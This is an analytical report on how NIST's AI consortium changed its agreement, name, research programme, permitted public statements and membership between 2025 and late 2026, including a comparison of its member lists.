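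The order also gave agencies a reason to revise the consortium's terms. Three White House advisers had to review all agency actions taken under President Biden's order on AI and identify any that conflicted with the new policy or hindered it. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, where appropriate and lawful. NIST had founded the consortium largely to carry out Biden's order, so it was an obvious candidate for review. But the new order does not mention the consortium, and it is not known whether the advisers asked for the March changes or NIST made them in anticipation.

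"Human flourishing" was already a Republican phrase. The National (2026), in its report on the consortium's later change of name, quotes a Republican commitment to AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". That commitment does little to define the phrase, and the order defines neither it nor "ideological bias".

There is a reasonable case for studying ideological bias. Millions of people ask chatbots about politics, and developers' training choices affect the answers. A public measurement agency could help people find out whether those answers favour one side, but it would need a definition of ideological bias to measure it. Without one, officials could apply the term to any research they disliked, including research on discrimination. This is a practical concern because NIST deleted "fairness" in the same rewrite.

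Much of the disagreement is about whether fairness research is an "engineered social agenda". Some of this research depends on contested values, because researchers must decide which differences between groups count as unfair. Testing whether a lending model breaks existing laws against discrimination is harder to call ideological.

In April 2025, Whitford reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. Whitford also noted that NIST had seen tension between science and politics before. Whitford's report is consistent with Wired's account.

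### Proposed or signed?

NIST sent the March 2025 version to members, but there is no public evidence that any member signed it. Wired called it an updated agreement, which could mean either a contract already in force or a text awaiting signatures. Under the 2023 agreement, an amendment bound a member only after that member signed it, and NIST could expel a member that refused to sign.

NIST's later documents are weak evidence that the March version never became the standard contract. In its notice about the consortium, NIST (2026) referred to the founding notice of 2023 and then went straight to the new changes. In its July 2026 guidance, NIST discussed the original members and the amendment they were then receiving, but didn't mention an earlier one. However, NIST had no particular need to mention it, and a member could have signed one amendment in 2025 and received a second a year later.

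Even if every member had signed the 2025 text, they may have done little work under it. NIST expected the consortium's activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which implies that they had largely stopped or slowed down before then. The text is still good evidence of what NIST wanted from members at the time.

### The AI Action Plan and the new name

Executive Order 14179 also gave officials 180 days to write an AI action plan, which the White House issued in July 2025. The plan recommended that the consortium bring NIST and industry together on a measurement science that would "promote the development of AI", according to FedScoop. A month before the plan's release, the Commerce Department had renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

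The plan included a separate instruction for NIST about its AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary guide on which much of the consortium's original work was based. Brookings, a think tank, reported that NIST was to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The instruction did not change any member's contract, but the revision would change the document that members' work was meant to improve. In 2023 NIST had asked them for models and products that would support safe and trustworthy AI "through" the framework.

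NIST acted on the recommendation about the consortium ten months later. On 29 May 2026 it published a notice (91 FR 32007) that renamed the body the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and revised the scope of its research. NIST said the action plan "mandated" the change, a stronger word than FedScoop's "recommendation".

The notice made several practical changes:

- Organisations can apply at any time, and NIST reviews new applications at intervals, probably twice a year. In 2023 it stopped taking letters after about ten weeks.
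- The first review was to begin within 60 days, or by 28 July 2026.
- Existing members do not have to apply again, but NIST may ask them to sign amendments that reflect the consortium's new direction.

In its announcement the same day, NIST was firmer about existing members, writing that they "must" sign. By the end of July it had sent draft amendments to every original member whose agreement was still active, so the announcement was a better guide than the notice to what members should expect.

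The announcement also shows that the consortium's stated purpose had narrowed. In the 2023 notice, NIST gave four reasons for expanding its work on AI measurement: managing the broad risks of AI, protecting the public and the planet, reducing uncertainty in markets, and encouraging "even more extraordinary" innovations. In 2026 NIST's deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, used nearly the same sentence but kept only the last reason. NIST also added the aim of promoting the use of US-developed AI technology.

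### The new research programme

Six task groups now do the consortium's work:

1. One writes early drafts of standards for testing and evaluating AI, which then go to the private organisations that set standards.
2. One helps to build tools for ARIA, NIST's risk-assessment programme.
3. One identifies the main gaps and unanswered questions in the science of evaluating AI.
4. One, called BENGAL, works with IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence, on the weaknesses of large language models.
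5. One writes templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests.
6. One works on chemical and biological security, restarting a group from the consortium's earlier period.

None of the six groups has "safety" in its name, but several still study risks. The BENGAL group studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. Misinformation is a surprising topic, since the action plan had included an instruction for NIST to remove the word from its risk framework. The group may study it because NIST wants intelligence analysts to be able to rely on language models, which they can't do if the output is false.

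Discrimination has no clear place in the new programme. BENGAL stands for "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations", but none of the four subjects NIST lists for the group concerns unequal treatment of people. The evaluation groups could address discrimination, but NIST does not mention it when describing them.

The notice also lists broader areas of work. *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary by the regulation-tracking service PolicyRisk, names 13 of them, including healthcare, energy, agriculture, forensic science, cybersecurity and high-security data centres. Another is the authentication of digital content, which NIST had cut from the agreement in March 2025, according to Wired. NIST therefore brought back at least one area of work that the Biden administration had wanted.

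### National-security research

NIST may now form separate groups for research related to national security. It alone decides who can take part, PolicyRisk reported, and participants must meet extra requirements on risk management and research security. NIST put off the rules for classified work until after the renamed consortium launched.

This is a considerable change for a consortium that began by promising open work, with a clause excluding national-security tests of specific models. The clause could remain in place if the restricted groups worked only on methods. But those groups would also be a natural place to test specific models, and NIST may have changed the clause to allow that.

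Membership is also less useful if some of the research takes place in groups that members have no right to join. Alder, the imaginary AI developer from earlier sections, would have a fair chance of admission, because NIST would need its models and engineers. Cedar, the three-person non-profit, might struggle to meet the security requirements however much it knew about testing. NIST encourages foreign organisations to apply to the consortium, but the security rules could easily keep them out of these groups too.

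Such restrictions keep dangerous findings from circulating widely. Restricting access is also more honest than pretending that the whole consortium can work on such questions together. But outsiders and most members will have little ability to judge the quality of the work.

### From 17 areas of expertise to 11

NIST's application page, updated on 20 October 2026, lists 11 areas in which members can offer expertise. The 2023 notice listed 17. NIST has since dropped seven of those and added one.

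| Change | Areas |
|---|---|
| Dropped | AI safety; trustworthy AI; responsible AI; AI red-teaming; human-AI teaming and interaction; socio-technical methods; AI fairness |
| Added | Security vulnerabilities |
| Kept | Data and its documentation; metrology; governance; system design and development; system deployment; testing and evaluation; explainability and interpretability; workforce skills; psychometrics; economic analysis |

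Wired had reported only three of these deletions in March 2025: safety, responsible AI and fairness. The other four had followed by October 2026.

Some of the deletions probably matter less than they seem to. "Trustworthy AI" and "responsible AI" are broad labels, and an organisation that used to offer them could describe much of the same work as governance or testing. Red-teamers could offer their skills under "security vulnerabilities", but that category is narrower than red-teaming. They may look for security flaws, such as a way to steal data through a chatbot, but also for problems that normally aren't security flaws, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts.

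Fairness, human-AI interaction and socio-technical methods have no close replacement. Socio-technical researchers study how a system behaves among the people and institutions that use it, such as whether nurses start ignoring an alarm that is wrong too often. The 2023 notice included a task on how people make sense of AI in different settings. A researcher could still measure such effects as part of testing or psychometrics, but NIST no longer asks for them by name.

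The consortium's statements of purpose changed in the same direction. The basic task, creating a new measurement science, stayed almost the same, but NIST and the White House kept changing what that science was supposed to promote.

| Date | Where the wording appears | What the measurement science should promote |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Founding notice | Development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI |
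| July 2025 | AI Action Plan, as FedScoop quoted it | Development of AI |
| May 2026 | Second notice | Development and use of AI |
| July 2026 | Members' approved public statement | Innovative and secure development and use of AI |
| October 2026 | Application page | Development of super intelligence |

NIST also dropped the promise that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". Those words came just before the founding notice's description of the consortium as a hub for interested parties, and the application page keeps that description without them. NIST now says it will give members the complete list of activities, goals and outcomes, but outsiders will still have little information about the consortium's work.

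### Why the page says "super intelligence"

On the October page, NIST asks for experts in "Super Intelligence Metrology" and "Super Intelligence Governance" without explaining the term. Because "superintelligence" usually means machines that surpass human intelligence, an applicant might think that NIST had abandoned today's AI to study such machines.

The probable explanation is *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September, three weeks before NIST updated the page. The order makes "super intelligence", or SI, the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Trump later called it "a much more accurate term" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal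 agencies*).

The areas of expertise support this explanation. "AI metrology" became "Super Intelligence Metrology", "AI governance" became "Super Intelligence Governance", and the rest of the list changed in the same way. NIST also missed some uses of "AI". The consortium is still called the NIST AI Consortium, and the form on the same page has a question about the "AI expertise" an applicant would bring. Giella found in December that some other federal agencies were also still using the old term.

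The new term should not affect members' legal duties for now. Dickey concluded in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged. That could change, because Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The period ended on 28 November. A definition limited to systems more capable than humans would exclude most of what the consortium tests, including ordinary products such as diagnostic software.

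### What members may say in public

The 2026 amendment replaces the approved statement in the 2023 agreement with a new one, which NIST published in its July guidance. It has four parts:

1. The member is collaborating with NIST in the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium.
2. The aim is a new measurement science that will promote "innovative and secure development and use of AI".
3. NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium, or endorse any product or service used in it.
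4. Readers can find more information in the Federal Register notices of 2023 and 2026.

The third part closely follows wording that NIST already used in its cybersecurity agreements. The first two parts leave out the word "safety", which used to appear in any statement that named the consortium because it was part of the old name. The statement also describes the work as a measurement science. In 2024, Scale AI and the Future of Privacy Forum, probably using the earlier text, had referred to guidelines instead.

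The rules on using the statement changed more than the statement itself. In 2023, members could use it freely but needed approval for advertising that used NIST's name. NIST now tells members that the amended agreement limits their public statements about the consortium to the approved text. It says they should make no further public statements and that it will take "appropriate action" against any who do.

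NIST gave this answer when someone asked whether a member could call itself "Member NIST AI Consortium" on LinkedIn or write there that it was excited to join. Taken literally, the answer rules out both. Members may share posts about the consortium only if NIST published them first. Many of the announcements members made in 2024, with quotations from their chief executives, would have broken this rule.

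Opinion articles have a separate procedure. A member planning to publish one should send the draft to the consortium's staff, who will work with NIST's public affairs office to "review and clear" it. NIST gave no deadline for its reply and no grounds for refusal. It also did not limit the procedure to articles about the consortium, though the general rule covers only statements on that subject. If Cedar wrote about auditing hiring software without mentioning the consortium, it could reasonably argue that it needed no clearance, though a cautious lawyer would probably advise sending the draft anyway.

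NIST has a legitimate interest in some of this, because a few of the consortium's hundreds of members will be tempted to present membership as government endorsement, and a single approved text is easy to police. But a rule against claiming endorsement would have dealt with that problem, and the broader rule also covers criticism. Biderman spoke to Wired under her own name about the 2025 rewrite. Under the amended agreement, the head of a member organisation who did the same would risk breaking NIST's rule. The restriction is more serious because NIST itself publishes so little about the consortium.

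The new limit binds only members that have signed the amendment.

### Names on the contract

Each contract must name everyone who takes part, and NIST's July instructions for updating the names could have caused delays. If a member's principal investigator, the person leading its research, had changed, NIST would correct the draft amendment before the member signed it. Other changes to the team needed a second amendment, which NIST would issue only after finishing the current round of amendments. New people had to wait for that second amendment before they could take part.

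Suppose Alder had named five engineers in early 2024 and four had since left, which would not be unusual at an AI company after two and a half years. When the task groups resumed in August 2026, Alder might have had only one engineer who was allowed to attend. It would have had to wait for the others, perhaps for months if many members were slow to sign.

### Which terms survived

NIST's 2026 documents confirm some of the agreement's terms but omit most of the ones that a company's lawyers would ask about.

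| Term in the 2023 agreement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Members sign a CRADA, or another agreement if the law bars them from signing one | Survives |
| The contract names each participant | Survives |
| A Consortium Manager runs the consortium | The post survives, but its final authority is unconfirmed |
| Members may use one approved statement | Survives with new wording and a ban on saying more |
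| Research plan | Revised |
| Fee of $1,000 a year | Unconfirmed |
| Agreement ends on 15 January 2029, with exit on 30 days' notice | Unconfirmed |
| Rules on secrets, publication, inventions and liability | Unconfirmed |
| No national-security tests of specific models | Unconfirmed |

Most of the unconfirmed terms probably still apply. NIST asked existing members to sign an amendment, and an amendment normally leaves in place whatever it does not mention. NIST described the changes as mainly affecting scope, and many of the other terms are standard in its consortia.

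The fee is less certain. PolicyRisk said that joining would cost nothing, but it was summarising a notice that, like the 2023 notice, did not mention the fee. The exclusion of national-security testing is the term most likely to have changed, given NIST's plans for restricted groups.

Checking this requires the amended text, but NIST offers the template only to "qualifying applicants", as it did in 2023. An organisation considering membership therefore still has to apply before it can see the contract.

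## How the membership changed between 2024 and late 2026

The consortium grew by roughly a third in its first ten months and later lost more members than it had gained. NIST's member page, updated on 20 October 2026, lists about 187 organisations, compared with 222 on the first list. The page includes 133 of the original 222, omits the other 89, and has 54 that were not on the first list. NIST does not explain there why any organisations are missing.

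### The totals NIST gave

| Date | Total | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | More than 200 | NIST's launch announcement |
| June 2024 | More than 280 | Elham Tabassi of NIST |
| December 2024 | More than 290 | NIST's account of the members' first meeting in person |
| May 2026 | More than 280 | NIST's announcement of the new name |
| October 2026 | About 187 | Names on NIST's member page |

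The May 2026 figure in the table seems to be an old one, so the drop of about 100 members over the next five months probably didn't happen. NIST wrote in the Federal Register notice, using the past tense, that the consortium "brought together" more than 280 organisations. Tabassi had given the same total two years earlier, and it is lower than the December 2024 total. FedScoop took the figure in the notice to be the highest the membership had reached.

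NIST does give the same number in the present tense on the consortium's main page, but some of that page is out of date. It still has the old promise of "open and transparent" work and a statement that NIST will announce new opportunities to join, although NIST has accepted applications continuously since May 2026. The total may well be left over from 2024 too, so the decline could have happened at any time after December 2024.

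For most of this period, new organisations could not apply. In December 2024 NIST described the consortium as closed to new members and expected to open a new application process in 2025. The call for members came out five months late, in May 2026, and the first review of applications was due in June. The application page has a creation date of 19 December 2025, so NIST may have had the form nearly ready by then.

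### Comparing the two lists

The October page has 190 lines, but Duquesne University, the University at Buffalo and the University at Albany are each listed twice, which leaves 187 names. Beckman Coulter, a maker of medical tests, and its parent company Danaher are very probably one member too, which would reduce the count to 186. NIST describes Danaher's entry as "formerly DH Diagnostics LLC", and its first list put Beckman Coulter between Deloitte and Digimarc, where "DH Diagnostics" would go alphabetically. The health insurer Kaiser and the accounting firm KPMG had separate entries in 2024 but now share a line, and counting them separately brings the total back to 187.

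Merging the double entries for the University of Oklahoma and for Buffalo reduces the first list's 224 names to 222 organisations. Several members appear under different names on the second list. Thomson Reuters is listed there as West Publishing Corporation, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as MIT. The comparison treats each of these as the same member, but counts GitHub and Microsoft separately, as both lists do. Intertrust, on the first list, and Intertek, on the second, are unrelated companies despite their similar names.

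Different choices about these cases would change the totals slightly. For example, if KPMG has left, 132 of the original members remain instead of 133.

Some members appear on neither list. The consortium had more than 290 members in December 2024, so at least 104 of them are absent from the October page. At most 89 of those were on the first list, so at least about 15 organisations, including the law firm Clifford Chance, joined after the launch and were gone by October 2026.

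### Who joined after the launch

The 54 newer names include the aerospace companies Boeing, Lockheed Martin and RTX, the software company Oracle, and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government. They also include the Future of Life Institute, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and Gray Swan, which tests AI systems for weaknesses. xAI appears as "SpaceXAI LLC (d/b/a X.AI Corp)".

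The joining dates that members announced are mostly early. LatticeFlow AI (2024), a Swiss company that tests AI models, announced its membership on 23 April 2024 and planned to work on capability evaluations. The University of Illinois followed in May and UNC Charlotte in October. The World Privacy Forum's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)* gives no date, but it uses the consortium's old name and counts "more than 200" participants, which suggests 2024.

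Two more companies are missing from the list that NIST published as its inaugural cohort, though both claimed to be original members. Infosys, an Indian technology company, called itself a founding member and said it had signed the agreement and planned to join all five working groups. Holistic AI, which sells tools for governing AI, called itself an "inaugural member". Such claims are poor evidence of when a member joined, because these companies may have been among the applicants NIST had chosen by February 2024 whose paperwork was unfinished, or they may have used the words loosely.

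All 54 could have joined in 2024, when the consortium grew by about 70 members. Some may instead have joined through the review that began in June 2026. The October page doesn't give joining dates, so it isn't evidence that the Trump administration's changes attracted these members.

Northrop Grumman was the only one of the largest American weapons makers on the first list. By October 2026, Boeing, Lockheed Martin, RTX and a subsidiary of General Dynamics had joined it. The subsidiary very probably joined before President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order in January 2025, because The Consulting Report's *GDIT Joins NIST AI Safety Consortium to Develop New AI Standards* describes a consortium that was carrying out that order. So it very probably did not join because of NIST's 2026 plan for restricted groups on national security. It is not known when the other three joined. Two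 large government contractors, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC, disappeared from the list.

xAI's case is similar. Its entry uses a name that reflects its merger with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, so NIST wrote or updated the entry after the merger. xAI could have joined long before under its old name. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reported that the company had signed a separate memorandum with the AI Safety Institute while Biden was president. Neither side had announced it, and it came to light when Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser, mentioned it on a podcast. The memorandum shows that xAI was willing to work with the institute by January 2025, but a company could sign one without belonging to the consortium.

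### Which kinds of member shrank

The table uses the same categories as the count of the first list, except that it combines technology companies, consultancies, contractors and companies in other industries, which are the hardest to tell apart.

| Kind of member | February 2024 | Missing by October 2026 | New | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and other companies, consultancies, contractors | 86 | 40 | 31 | 77 |
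| Universities and colleges | 36 | 8 | 13 | 41 |
| Civil-society groups, labour, think tanks and other non-profits | 33 | 20 | 3 | 16 |
| Trade, professional and standards bodies | 21 | 4 | 1 | 18 |
| AI developers | 19 | 6 | 1 | 14 |
| Banks and other financial companies | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| AI safety research groups | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Health providers and companies | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Public bodies | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
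| **Total** | **222** | **89** | **54** | **187** |

The number of non-profits outside AI safety research fell by half. The missing ones include the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Data & Society, the Free Software Foundation, UnidosUS and the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, which had been labour's only representative. The number would still have fallen if a few organisations were categorised differently. The consortium still had members that work on discrimination or privacy. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Queer in AI stayed, and Black in AI and the World Privacy Forum joined.

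By contrast, all eight safety research groups stayed in the consortium after it took "safety" out of its name, and the Future of Life Institute and the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience joined them. They stayed perhaps partly because the new programme still includes plenty of work that suits them, such as evaluation methods and chemical and biological security. Much less of the six task groups' work is relevant to a civil-rights organisation.

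The AI developers no longer listed are the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Databricks, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Imbue and Stability AI. All but Imbue are known mainly for releasing open models or supporting them. The pattern is hard to interpret, because Meta and NVIDIA also release models openly and are still listed. NIST kept all the leading closed developers, whose models it could least easily study without their help.

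The number of universities grew. Thirteen are new, including the University of California, Berkeley, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Virginia, while eight are missing, including Stanford, Princeton and New York University. Four of the seven banks are gone, including Bank of America and Wells Fargo, though the Bank Policy Institute still represents the industry. The other categories are too small to support any conclusion. The public bodies, for example, lost California's technology department and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services and gained CISA.

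### Why 89 names disappeared

The simplest explanation is that many members did not sign the 2026 amendment, which NIST had made compulsory. NIST updated the member page less than three months after it finished sending out the drafts.

Some of the 89 members that did not sign could still return, because not all of them necessarily refused. The consortium had been largely inactive, and the people who had handled membership in 2024 may have changed jobs. NIST evidently expected some members to miss its messages, since it told those who had not received a draft to "check all relevant inboxes". A bank could easily have let its membership end because nobody there remembered the project. Others may have wanted to stay but were still waiting in October for NIST to correct their drafts.

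The amendment can't explain every missing name. NIST sent drafts to the original members "with active CRADAs", which implies that some organisations' agreements had already ended by July 2026, before they could accept or reject the new terms. Some may have left because of the March 2025 version of the agreement.

Unpaid fees could account for some of these earlier exits. A founding member owed $3,000 by January 2026, for a consortium that was doing little. Pfizer and Accenture could easily afford that but are no longer members, while two very small firms, Erika Britt Consulting and Civic Hacker, still are. If fees played a part, large companies more likely forgot to pay than decided they couldn't afford it. It is not known whether NIST removed anyone for not paying.

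Mergers and closures explain only a few of the departures. In 2024, Cisco bought Robust Intelligence and Deloitte bought the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Both buyers are still members, so staff from the acquired organisations may still take part. Benefits Data Trust, a non-profit that helped people claim public benefits, closed the same year. Mergers and closures probably explain other departures among the smaller companies, but mergers do not explain those of Stanford and Bank of America.

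NIST may also have tidied the list, for instance by dropping three provisional members that had never signed. Many entries now use formal, contract-style names, such as "Trustees of Indiana University", which suggests that NIST consulted its contract records. But it can't have used those records alone, because in each of the four duplicated pairs, one entry looks like a contract name and the other like the name the public knows, as if NIST had combined two lists without checking for overlaps. A name on the page therefore doesn't prove that the organisation signed the amendment or has a current agreement.

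The remaining possible explanation is deliberate withdrawal. Some non-profits had good reasons to leave, because NIST had dropped fairness from the expertise it wanted and the amendment limited what members could say in public, a heavy restriction for an organisation that campaigns. The large fall in the number of non-profits fits this explanation, but it fits others equally well. For example, a small non-profit with no relevant task group might have stopped giving its time. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which had as much reason as anyone to object to the loss of fairness research, is still listed on the page.

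Without a statement from EleutherAI or its correspondence with NIST, its disappearance from the list is no better evidence of a protest than Bank of America's. Protest may seem more likely in EleutherAI's case because its head, Stella Biderman, had commented publicly on the 2025 rewrite, but she had accepted that the plan had to change, which doesn't suggest that EleutherAI meant to leave.
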